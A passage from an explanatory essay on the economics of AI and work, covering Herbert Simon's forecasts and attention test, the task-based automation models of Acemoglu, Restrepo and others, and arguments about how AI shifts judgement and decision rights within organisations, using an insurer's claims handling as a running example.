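Simon thought people would keep their advantage longest in flexible problem-solving, using their eyes and hands, and walking over rough ground. He expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within about ten years but thought they were much further from replacing the eyes, hands and legs. By Langlois's account, he expected people to move out of assembly work and routine maintenance and into design, management and personal service. Managers would spend less time supervising. Simon also wrote that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen."

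How fast this happened would depend partly on how much firms rearranged work to suit the machines. Simon thought firms could cope with an unpredictable environment either by making the machine more adaptable or by making the environment simpler. Langlois compares the explorers who walked across America with the railway companies, which laid tracks so that a fast but inflexible machine could cross. Allianz simplified Nemo's environment by giving it only small claims of a single type.

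### A test for information systems

By 1971 Simon had turned from the capabilities of computers to the effect of their output on the people who received it. His talk *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* begins with a neighbour's pair of rabbits, which had multiplied. Simon observes that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload*, 2015). In the same way, information consumes the attention of its recipients, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

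Recipients bear most of the cost of information. Simon suggested that his friends work out what *The New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces another of Simon's examples, in which a foreign ministry's teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the foreign minister and the staff could read that much more.

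Simon's remedy was a design rule, which *Information and Attention* quotes in full. A new computer system or office unit reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information that they used to receive than it produces, or, in Simon's words, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". It can do this by storing material they would otherwise have to receive, or by turning it into something quicker to read.

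Anyone can apply the rule to an AI system:

1. Add up the hours people used to spend receiving information that the system now receives for them.
2. Add up the hours people spend on what the system sends them, including the time to check and correct it.
3. Count everyone in the organisation, not just the system's users.
4. Subtract the second total from the first. The system saves attention only if the result is positive.

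The clerk in the example spent thirty-five minutes checking each spoilage claim. If an employee now reads a summary in five minutes, the system saves thirty minutes a claim, or 500 hours over 1,000 claims. If the employee distrusts the summaries and repeats the checks on some files, the saving shrinks, and it disappears when the employee reopens six files in seven. If an LLM writes a weekly market report for sixty managers, and each spends five minutes on it without cutting any other reading, the firm loses five hours of attention a week, even if the report cost nothing to write. A system also saves no attention by reading a million documents that nobody used to read.

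The test measures time but not what the time was worth. A system that hides the one file the manager needed passes easily, and Simon wanted designers to ask first how much information a system could withhold. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who commented on the talk, thought attention included not just receiving a message but also recognising what matters, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. He wanted organisations to keep some duplicate channels so that a single filter could not lose something important. Duplicates take up attention, so a firm that follows his advice should accept a somewhat worse score on Simon's test.

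### Dividing an organisation by its decisions

Simon applied this reasoning to the whole organisation in *Applying Information Technology to Organization Design* (1973). He thought that the main problem for organisations had shifted from producing efficiently to making decisions. He therefore argued that a designer should set aside the chart of departments, list the decisions the organisation has to make, and split them into groups that need little information from each other. Simon had earlier used this idea, near-decomposability, to explain departments, and he now used it as a rule for redrawing them.

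In an insurer with separate departments for policies, fraud and payments, a claim for spoiled food might wait in three queues. A designer following Simon would start from the questions the claim raises. Two people or programs can check at the same time whether the policy covers spoiled food and whether the power failed, because the two questions are almost independent. Judging whether the customer is honest depends partly on whether the power failed, so that decision has to come later or use the same evidence. Nemo's agents divide the work in roughly this way.

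The method assumes that somebody can identify the decisions. *Making Choices Rational* criticises Simon for treating decisions as choices that individuals make deliberately to solve problems. It cites Robert Burgelman's study of the chipmaker Intel, where internal rules and processes had changed the company's strategy long before its managers formally decided to change it. In such a firm, a list of official decisions would miss the important one. The criticism applies less to claims handling, where each case ends in a recorded payment or refusal.

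### The forecast that middle managers would disappear

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler made a bolder forecast in *Management in the 1980's*, a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article. They expected computers and their specialists to take the planning of work away from middle managers, as industrial engineers had earlier taken it away from factory workers. Large firms would recentralise, with top managers doing more of the planning and innovation. A few middle managers would move up, but many of the rest would have more routine jobs with lower status and pay.

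Simon also expected computers to centralise some middle-management decisions. But Leavitt and Whisler thought that senior people would keep the large decisions, while Simon argued from comparative advantage that executives could lose some of them. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at choosing investments and only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, he wrote, the computers would choose the investments and the executives would handle the grievances.

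Middle management grew for twenty years. Drucker, in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, dates the start of the boom to the time when experts were predicting the end of middle management. *Slimming Management's Midriff* reports that in many companies middle management had been growing three or four times faster than sales. Simon's 1971 test suggests one reason, which is that computers that produced more reports created more work for the people who had to read them. Firms later made cuts. *Middle Management Downsizing* reports that nearly all of the thousand largest American firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, but that thirty years of research had produced inconsistent findings about the part computers played. Scholars also disagreed about centralisation, and *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* (Zannetos and Sertel,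 1970) had already found a full spectrum of arguments. The same computer can let head office watch every branch or let every branch do its own analysis, so the effect may depend on who controls it.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines match human problem-solving by about 1970 | Wrong by about half a century |
| Machines can do any human work by about 1985 | Wrong on the date, and still untrue of much manual work |
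| Eyes, hands and legs are harder to replace than reasoning | Held |
| Work shifts from assembly and routine maintenance to design, management and personal service | Largely held |
| Average American family income reaches $28,000 in 2006, in 1966 prices | More than twice the actual figure |
| Middle managers thin out by the 1980s (Leavitt and Whisler) | Wrong until about 1980, with the cause of later cuts in dispute |
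| People keep their jobs and real wages rise even when machines can do everything | Not yet tested |

AGIRecord's *simon-1965*, an entry in an online list of AI forecasts, counts the 1985 prediction as wrong because no machine that year could do arbitrary human work. Simon judged his own record more leniently. In a 1994 interview that Langlois cites, he said that all his predictions had come true except the one that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that this was off by only a factor of four. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about forty years after the forecast. Shalizi, whose work with Farrell comes closest to the strong reorganisation claim, writes in *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* that Simon was wrong about the long-term impact of computers, as everyone was, but that his errors are still instructive.

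Simon's income forecast failed because growth was slower than he expected. His figures for 1986 and 2006 imply growth of 3.5% a year. The average American family received a little under $80,000 in 2006, or about $12,500 in 1966 prices.

LLMs have weakened Langlois's defence of Simon more than Simon's own argument. Langlois argued in 2002 that machines would remain narrow specialists because simplifying the work would nearly always be cheaper than building an adaptable machine. But an LLM is adaptable from the start, and a firm can give it a new job by writing new instructions. Simon's economics did not depend on machines staying narrow. He claimed that people would keep working, at rising wages, once machines could do most jobs. The survival of employment since 1960 is weak evidence for this claim, however, because machines could not do most jobs for most of that period.

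## The case that automation replaces labour task by task

Simon argued that workers would receive most of the gains from automation, but he had no way to tell which tasks machines would take over, or when wages would fall instead of rising. Economists have since built a model to answer both questions. Its defenders see AI as the latest in a long series of machines that do particular tasks more cheaply than people can, and they think a theory of jobs should begin with the cost of each task.

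### From machines to tasks

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) models inventions that save labour but require more capital. A firm buys such an invention only if the labour it saves costs more than the extra machinery. If a machine costs $12 for every hour of work it replaces, firms will buy it where the wage is $20 and keep their workers where the wage is $5. Zeira concluded that only countries with high productivity adopt these inventions, which widens the gap between them and other countries.

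In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane shifted the analysis from whole occupations to tasks, as *The Agentic Economy* (2026) recounts. They distinguished routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, from non-routine ones. Computers replaced people in routine work such as record-keeping but made people more productive in much non-routine work, such as persuading a client. Routine tasks closely resemble Simon's programmed decisions. LLMs have blurred the boundary between routine and non-routine tasks because they can do much of the work whose rules nobody has written down.

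Acemoglu and Restrepo combined these ideas in a model of the whole economy. Imagine all the tasks of production arranged along a line from N − 1 to N, with the tasks that suit machines best on the left. A threshold, I, marks how far automation has got. Machines do everything to the left of I, because there they are cheaper, and people do everything to the right. In the simplest version, the economy spends the same amount on every task. Labour's share of income is then the length of the line that people still cover:

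labour's share = N − I

total wages = (N − I) × output

Automation moves I to the right, which has two effects on wages. The displacement effect is the fall in N − I. The productivity effect is the rise in output because the machines are cheaper than the workers they replace. Suppose output is $100 billion and people do 60% of the tasks, so total wages are $60 billion. Machines then take over another 6% of tasks, and labour's share falls to 54%. Output must rise by 11% to keep total wages at $60 billion. If the new machines are only slightly cheaper than people and output rises by 1%, total wages fall to $54.5 billion. If output rises by 15%, they increase to $62 billion. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that displace workers without saving much money "so-so technologies", and in their model these are worse for workers than machines that do the same tasks at a much lower cost.

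New tasks work in the opposite direction. When firms invent work that only people can do, N increases and labour's share recovers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. In the example, new tasks worth 6% of the line would restore labour's share to 60%. In recent support of this idea, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new kinds of work also create new kinds of expertise, for which employers pay extra. The model does not guarantee that new tasks will appear as fast as firms automate old ones.

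The simplest version also assumes that spending on a task stays the same however cheap the task becomes. Often it doesn't: an insurer that can check the weather for nothing still needs somebody to settle the claim, and settling takes up more of its budget. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work through an economy in which tasks are poor substitutes for each other (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any work a person can). With equal amounts of labour and capital, and m for the share of tasks that machines do, their assumptions give

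output = 1 / (m² + (1 − m)²).

The table sets output and wages at 100 before automation begins.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10% | 122 | 120 | 99% |
| 30% | 172 | 146 | 84% |
| 40% | 192 | 133 | 69% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |

In this model economy, nearly all the gain goes to workers at first, because machines take over some tasks and workers can concentrate on the rest. Wages peak when machines do about 30% of the work, and by 50% they have fallen back to their starting level. Rising wages early in automation are therefore poor evidence of what will happen to wages later.

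### Acemoglu's forecast

To apply the model to AI, economists need to know which tasks AI can do, and they usually estimate this with an exposure measure. The US government's O*NET database lists the tasks of each occupation. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou, then at OpenAI, and colleagues had raters judge whether an LLM could at least halve the time each task took with no loss of quality. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this test. If seven of a claims handler's ten tasks meet it, the score is 70%. The score reflects what the raters thought LLMs could do, so it doesn't measure how much firms will automate or what will happen to the handler.

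Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, turned such scores into a forecast for the American economy. He first circulated the paper in April 2024. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy that a technology affects times the average cost saving there. *AI Economics* (2026) breaks the same formula into four numbers, and Acemoglu's were these:

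1. AI could do or help with 19.9% of tasks, weighted by the wages that employers pay for them.
2. Within ten years it would be profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On these tasks AI would save 27% of labour costs, the average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support.
4. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so 27% off the labour bill is 14.4% off the whole.

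Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then reduced this estimate to about 0.53%, because the experiments had tested tasks that were easy to learn. An earlier draft, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain at 0.71%.

The formula makes it easy to see which of these numbers matters most.

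| Exposed tasks | Profitable share of them | Labour saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 19.9% | 23% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 17% |

The profitable share has the most room to rise and the weakest connection to LLMs. Acemoglu took it from a study of computer vision, in which many firms would have had to pay for their own system, whereas a firm can rent an LLM by the month. The 27% saving came from early assistants that helped a person draft a memo or answer a customer, so it is weak evidence about agents that do the whole job. The forecast was reasonable for the tools of 2023, which are now out of date.

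Newer estimates are mostly higher, and almost all of the disagreement is about the inputs. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the LLM Claude, estimated from users' conversations that the models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted them within a decade. That figure depends on Claude's own estimates of how long tasks would take without AI.

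Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so the 17% in the last row of the table is only a rough guide. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but leaves out the most important channels. It argues that if AI speeds up research, the rate of productivity growth could double, and that a sum over existing tasks would miss this completely. This is a good objection to Acemoglu's use of the task model, but not to the model itself, since research consists of tasks too.

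### Why economists leave organisation out

None of these calculations includes managers or departments. The model's defenders see this omission as deliberate, because tasks, wages and machine prices appear in public statistics, whereas few firms record who influences whose decisions. An outsider can check each number in Acemoglu's forecast and replace any that look wrong, as the table does. The model also links technology to pay, which Simon's theory of organisations never did, and it covers the extreme case in which machines can do everything.

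Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out that case. He writes the amount of any kind of work that the economy completes as

work done = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power that firms devote to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, including physical and social work. It can still be very large.

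Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as energy production, logistics and decision-making. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary. As computing power grows without limit, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while people keep some supplementary work. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If only people did some bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the economy would gain by using computers for it as well.

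Wages then depend on the cost of computing. Suppose a claims handler can enter data, which a computer does for $1 an hour, or settle disputes, which would take $9 of computing an hour. The handler will settle disputes and earn $9 an hour, because that is what the employer saves. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate that work, since otherwise firms would automate it. This is the same limit as the one on the letter-writing clerk's pay in Simon's office, applied to the whole economy.

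Restrepo proves that total wages nonetheless end up at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always withdraw as a group into a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, and it weakens if the people in the zone must compete with data centres for land and energy. It also applies to workers as a group, so some can lose heavily. Wages change gradually when computing power is the constraint, but if the constraint is the invention of new methods, a worker's pay can collapse as soon as a machine can do the last task that required that kind of worker.

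As output grows and wages do not, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo illustrates this with the raw speed of hardware. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and might one day reach 10⁵⁴, whereas a human brain manages perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lowest estimate for the brain, today's computers match the speed of only 100,000 brains, and the world has about 3.5 billion workers. Computing power would have to grow some 35,000-fold to match them, so on these figures the limit is a long way off. However, raw speed is only a rough proxy for α, because a computer can do some kinds of work with far fewer operations than a brain.

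The result also depends on its main premise. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if some physical bottleneck tasks are impossible or extremely costly to automate, labour's share settles above zero. Simon expected eyes, hands and legs to be the hardest to replace, so this part of his forecast supports a lasting share for labour. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model automation that advances as firms collect data. When automation eventually covers every task, growth is explosive but wages stagnate in the long run, and the last tasks are automated very slowly.

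### When tasks depend on one another

Adding up tasks one by one assumes that automating one leaves the others unchanged. Radiology is a familiar counterexample. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) points out that software can find abnormalities in a scan, but the radiologist also compares them with the patient's history, decides how urgent they are and signs the report. Economists in the task tradition have dealt with this dependence between tasks in several ways.

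One argument uses Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, every step must go well for the product to be worth anything. Autor applied the model to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He argued that cheaper or more reliable machines raise "the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

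*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. The qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others. Suppose that a job has three tasks and that quality is proportional to the time spent. A worker who divides the day equally produces a quality of 1 in each, and the product is worth 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine takes over one task at quality 0.5, the worker can raise each of the other two to 1.5. The product is then worth 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125, so automating the task increases the product's value even though the machine is only half as good as the worker was. Automating a second task increases the value further only if the machine's quality exceeds 0.75, and automating the third only if it exceeds 3, because a worker who spends the whole day on one task achieves a quality of 3.

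With a machine of quality 0.8 on two tasks, this worker produces almost twice as much in a day as before, even though an exposure score would rate the job as two-thirds automated and therefore in danger. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other, and that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, though this protection ends once no task needs the worker.

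Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, look at the order in which people do things. If AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. If it does several steps in a row, the person can check only the last. Let t be the time that one check takes and q the chance that AI gets a step right. When an attempt fails, AI tries again and the person checks again, so the expected time is

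t / (q₁ × q₂ × q₃)

for a chain of three steps. Their example, with the times read as minutes, has these steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per check | Chance AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken separately, the first two steps are quicker by hand and only the third is worth giving to AI. Dividing the work this way takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and a person checks the end result, the work takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. AI does the second step even though it fails at it seven times in ten, because stopping for a person to do it would take longer than trying again. A model that assigned each task to whoever does it better would wrongly give the first two steps to a person.

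The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a workflow has two hard steps (each 6 minutes by hand, 3.5 to check, and a 30% chance that AI succeeds) and two easy ones (each 8 minutes by hand, 6 to check, and a 70% chance). If hard and easy steps alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest, at 28 minutes. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. Both workflows have the same exposure score, but AI does half the steps in the second and none in the first.

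Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in data on how people use Claude. They found that AI does neighbouring steps together more often than would happen by chance, and that it does a smaller share of the work where the steps that suit it are scattered. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so an LLM supplied it for most occupations, but the patterns also hold in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. Because the data only show where people use AI, they can't confirm that chains save as much time as the model implies.

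The large saving in the example depends on how quickly a person can check work without seeing how AI did it. If the final check took ten minutes instead of four, the three-step chain would take 39 minutes, longer than the 35.4 minutes it was meant to improve on. The model also assumes that the check catches every failure, which is optimistic when a claim looks plausible but rests on the wrong weather record.

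In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson explain why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. They assume that anyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken. If machines take the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If machines take the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. Computers took over simple bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who became fewer and better paid between 1980 and 2018. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding parts of their job to computers, and over the same period they became more numerous and worse paid. Autor and Thompson concede that falling demand for bookkeeping might also explain why the number of accounting clerks fell.

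Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the same reasoning applies to AI. An insurance claims handler's job would require more expertise if software settled the simple claims and left the disputes, but less if software investigated every claim and left the handler to confirm the payment. Both kinds of software could remove the same number of tasks. High pay in the surviving jobs can also hide a collapse in total labour income because, according to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), very few such jobs may remain near full automation.

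### Whether deciding is one more task

Simon would have said that even these models leave out earlier decisions. Demirer and colleagues take the list of steps as fixed, so somebody has already decided that a spoilage claim needs a weather check. The firm must also have decided what counts as success, or in Simon's terms chosen its aspiration level, before anyone can calculate the chance of achieving it.

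The models also assume that firms have knowledge Simon thought they lacked. Demirer and colleagues prove that a firm can compute the cheapest arrangement, or approximate it as closely as the firm likes, even though the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps. But to do this, the firm has to know how long every step takes and how often AI will fail at it, and it seldom knows this about a tool it hasn't used yet. A real firm is more likely to stop at an arrangement that works well enough, and two firms with identical tasks may stop at different ones.

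The models also treat checking only as a cost. In a machine version of uncertainty absorption, a person who checks the end of a chain of steps doesn't see what AI discarded along the way. The models count all the time saved, but they count what the firm no longer learns about its customers only if that makes a later step fail.

Defenders of the task model reply that deciding and supervising are tasks too. An economist can add "set the fraud limit" to the insurer's list and compare the cost of having a person or a machine do it. Restrepo already counts decision-making as bottleneck work and expects computers to do it. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks AI could in principle replace any job that people can do over the internet, including well-paid jobs guiding large organisations. He foresees larger organisations with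 fewer people directing them. The reply is a convincing answer to the claim that judgement is safe from automation because it isn't a task.

The task-by-task case is less convincing as a reason to ignore organisation, because some decisions change the amount of work in every other task. The claims manager's fraud limit is 6%, above which staff check every claim by hand. At a reported rate of 5%, lowering the limit to 4% would create 583 hours of work on 1,000 claims, at thirty-five minutes each. Setting the limit might take an hour, so automating it would save little, but the choice of limit determines whether the department needs several more clerks. Nobody could predict this from a list of tasks and their costs without also knowing who sets the limit, what they know and what they want.

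Economists can add such choices to the model, and Demirer and colleagues have begun to do so. In their long-run version, the firm also decides how to divide work into jobs, balancing the higher pay that broad jobs require against the cost of handing work from one person to another. AI reduces the skill that a broad job needs, but it may also make handing work over cheaper, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

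## The case that AI redistributes judgement

Farrell and Shalizi study AI by looking at decisions, such as where to set a fraud limit. They ask what information reaches the people who decide, what is left out on the way, and who benefits from the omission. They developed this approach with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject the common view that LLMs are becoming intelligent agents. They instead compare LLMs with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information gathered by others.

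### How institutions simplify the world

The argument starts from Simon's view that people rely on institutions to make a complicated world simple enough to act on. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices do this. A manufacturer buying copper needs to know what copper costs, but not which mine has flooded or who else wants the metal. Bureaucracies simplify the world with categories and statistics, such as taxable income or the unemployment rate.

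Farrell and Shalizi call each of these a coarse-graining, a summary that keeps some details of something complex and discards the rest. Nobody can tell from the price of copper that the mine flooded. Sometimes the discarded details matter. Farrell and colleagues point out that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble behind the 2008 crisis was building.

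On this view, an LLM summarises written culture much as prices summarise the economy. It is a statistical summary of an enormous body of text, and people can question it in ordinary language. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants. Most questions people ask an LLM are not in its training text, and it can answer them only because training makes it treat some different-looking passages as similar. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, notes that this smoothing also determines which distinctions the model ignores.

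Simon had an unusual reason to think of organisations and programs together. In January 1956 the computer for the Logic Theory Machine had not yet arrived, so he and Newell ran the program on people. They gave Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students each a card with the rules for one part of the program or the contents of its memory. The group proved the theorems it was given.

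### What a grade leaves out

Farrell and Shalizi take their main example from the historian William Cronon. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. Grading helped all honest traders. It also helped the owners of grain elevators, the storehouses that bought from farmers, because they could mix grain across the grades.

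Suppose top-grade wheat must score 60 for quality and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while wheat that scores 50 to 59 sells for $0.90. One farmer delivers 100 bushels that score 66 and gets $100. Another delivers 100 that score 54 and gets $90. The elevator owner mixes them into 200 bushels that score 60 and sells the lot as top grade for $200. The owner makes the $10 profit only because the grades leave out how far each load is above or below the line. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the grading looked like a technical matter.

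A farmer could learn what counted as top-grade wheat, but nobody can list what an LLM discards when it summarises a file, so the people who lose out may find it even harder to complain. Farrell and Shalizi expect the losses to fall mostly on unusual cases, since engineers train statistical models to do well on average. The political scientist Daniel Berliner has the same worry about public consultations. An LLM can sort ten thousand comments into common complaints, but it may miss the one that describes a problem nobody had thought of.

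In Nemo's case, the unusual customer might be a household whose power failed because a lorry hit a pole on a calm day. The weather agent would find no matching storm. Nemo sends experienced handlers any claim it would reject, so this customer would probably face a delay rather than lose money. At an insurer that had dismissed those handlers, the customer might lose money as well.

The framework is more useful for raising questions than for making forecasts. Farrell and Shalizi consider a government that uses LLMs to assess its provincial officials, and they decline to predict who would gain. The centre could read far more than before, but the officials would write many of the documents it read. One part of the argument is also out of date, because Shalizi wrote in April 2025 that LLMs are not reasoning or planning systems, and AI agents now plan and carry out work of many steps. The point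 about summaries still holds, since an agent that handles a claim also has to treat some details as irrelevant. But such an agent makes part of the decision as well as passing on what other people wrote.

### Separating prediction from judgement

Economists have a version of the argument that is easier to calculate with. Gans and Goldfarb, who built the O-ring model of automation, had earlier worked with Ajay Agrawal on the effect of AI on decisions. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the textbook optimiser, who gives each action x the value

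Σ P(θ | s) × u(x, θ),

where P(θ | s) is the probability of a state of the world θ given the evidence s, and u(x, θ) is the payoff in that state. Prediction supplies the probabilities. Judgement, in their narrow sense, is the slow and costly work of finding out the payoffs. A bank that is certain whether a card payment is fraudulent needs little judgement. If it is unsure, it also has to know how much worse it is to approve a fraud than to embarrass an honest customer at the till.

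When one person makes both the estimate and the valuation, nobody else can tell the two apart. Software that supplies the estimate separates them, so someone else can make the valuation.

Suppose that an insurer receives 1,000 claims of $300 each. Of these, 700 have a 2% risk of fraud, 200 have a 15% risk and 100 have a 40% risk. Staff can pay a claim at once or check it first. A check takes thirty-five minutes, costs $30 and always reveals the truth. It also makes honest customers wait, and no record shows what that costs the firm. The handlers ignore it. The director fears that customers will leave, and puts the cost at $30 for each honest customer who waits. If f is the risk of fraud and w is the cost of the wait, then

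cost of paying at once = 300f

cost of checking = 30 + (1 − f) × w.

With w = 0, the handlers check every claim with a risk above 10%. With w = 30, the director would check only those above about 18%. They disagree about the 200 claims in the middle group.

Without AI, a handler must spend three minutes on a claim's file, at a cost of $2.50, to learn its risk. The director knows only the average risk, 8.4%, so the director's best instruction to staff would be to pay every claim. The table shows what each arrangement costs by the director's reckoning, assuming the AI's risk scores are free and as accurate as the handlers' estimates.

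| Who decides | Source of the risk estimate | Claims checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director, without AI | Average for all claims | 0 | $25,200 |
| Handlers, without AI | Reading each file | 300 | $22,600 |
| Handlers, with AI | Score for each claim | 300 | $20,100 |
| Director, with AI | Score for each claim | 100 | $18,000 |

Without AI, the director does best to leave the decision to the handlers, although they don't consider customers' patience. With AI, the director does best to set a limit of 18% and have the handlers apply it. The handlers still do the checks but no longer choose which claims to check. If the coarse-grained scores miss things a handler would have noticed in the file, and those misses cost more than $4,600 per thousand claims, the director should still have the handlers read the files and decide.

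In *From prediction to transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) expect decision rights to move to wherever people still need judgement. Goldfarb gave the example of hiring in a BRINK interview, *AI Will Have a Revolutionary Effect on Executive Decision-Making*. Company leaders can choose what the AI should predict about applicants and what score an applicant needs, which takes power from individual human resources managers. Decisions can also pass to someone in a different role. Once software estimates the chance that a mass in a scan is malignant, someone still has to weigh a needless biopsy against a missed cancer, and the radiologist may not be the best person to do it.

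Better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, consider a choice between a safe option and a risky one. For example, an insurer considering a new city stays out if it has no good forecast, and only an opportunity that others have missed would change that decision. If a forecast shows that the market is promising, the insurer enters unless somebody spots a hidden cost. Better prediction therefore makes employees who are good at finding drawbacks more useful, and those who are good at finding opportunities less so.

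AI can also leave some decisions without human judgement. In the same paper, a manager who watches more kinds of decision judges each less well. The manager therefore does best by focusing on the decisions where judgement matters most and accepting the machine's answer on the rest, including some that human attention would have improved. The manager keeps formal authority over those other decisions, but the machine has real authority.

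The model also does not guarantee that judgement stays human. When employees overrule a machine, it can learn from their corrections to predict what they would have done. Agrawal and colleagues point out that employees may have a reason to sabotage this training, and that rare events and private information limit it. Their assumption that only people can work out payoffs was more plausible in 2018 than it is now. A director can ask an LLM how many customers a day's delay would lose, and may adopt the answer.

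### Better predictions and worse decisions

The director's limit improves matters only if $30 is roughly the right figure. Jemielniak, in *The Optimization Trap*, argues that organisations often get this part wrong, so that AI makes their decisions less rational even while its predictions improve. Jemielniak, a management scholar at Kozminski University in Warsaw, takes from Simon and March a demanding idea of rationality. A rational organisation notices when its categories no longer fit, can restate a problem, and asks whether its goal is worth pursuing. He describes four mechanisms by which AI weakens these abilities:

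- Proxy optimisation replaces a goal with something measurable. An American healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, the algorithm underestimated their needs.
- Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. In experiments, operators with automated aids acted on wrong advice and also overlooked problems that the aids had not flagged.
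- Decontextualisation removes the particulars of a case. Automated welfare systems in the United States denied benefits to people who qualified but did not fit the form, such as homeless applicants with no fixed address.
- The suppression of reflexive judgement means that people stop questioning their own premises. A precise score discourages them from asking whether it measures the right thing. At the insurer, this would happen if nobody ever went back to the director's $30.

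Jemielniak offers no new data, and most of his evidence concerns scoring systems that predate LLMs. The healthcare and welfare cases show that algorithms did harm, but not that the decisions they replaced were better. An LLM can read a homeless applicant's explanation, which a form with a compulsory address field has no room for. LLMs therefore weaken decontextualisation more than the other mechanisms. They may make automation bias worse, since they give fluent reasons for their recommendations.

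A decision can also go wrong even when nobody defers too much and every contribution is sound. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. Assumptions and doubts can weaken a little at each stage until the executive no longer has adequate grounds for the decision. The paper calls this qualification attrition. It is similar to uncertainty absorption but does not depend on length, since a one-page summary can keep a crucial caveat that a long report buries. The paper proposes the mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs.

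### Values that come with the model

If a firm buys its AI from a vendor, some of the judgement may move outside the firm. Vendors train their models towards values such as safety and honesty, which is known as alignment. The firm can change its prompts but not that training. *Behavioural feasible set* tests how far alignment limits what a model will recommend.

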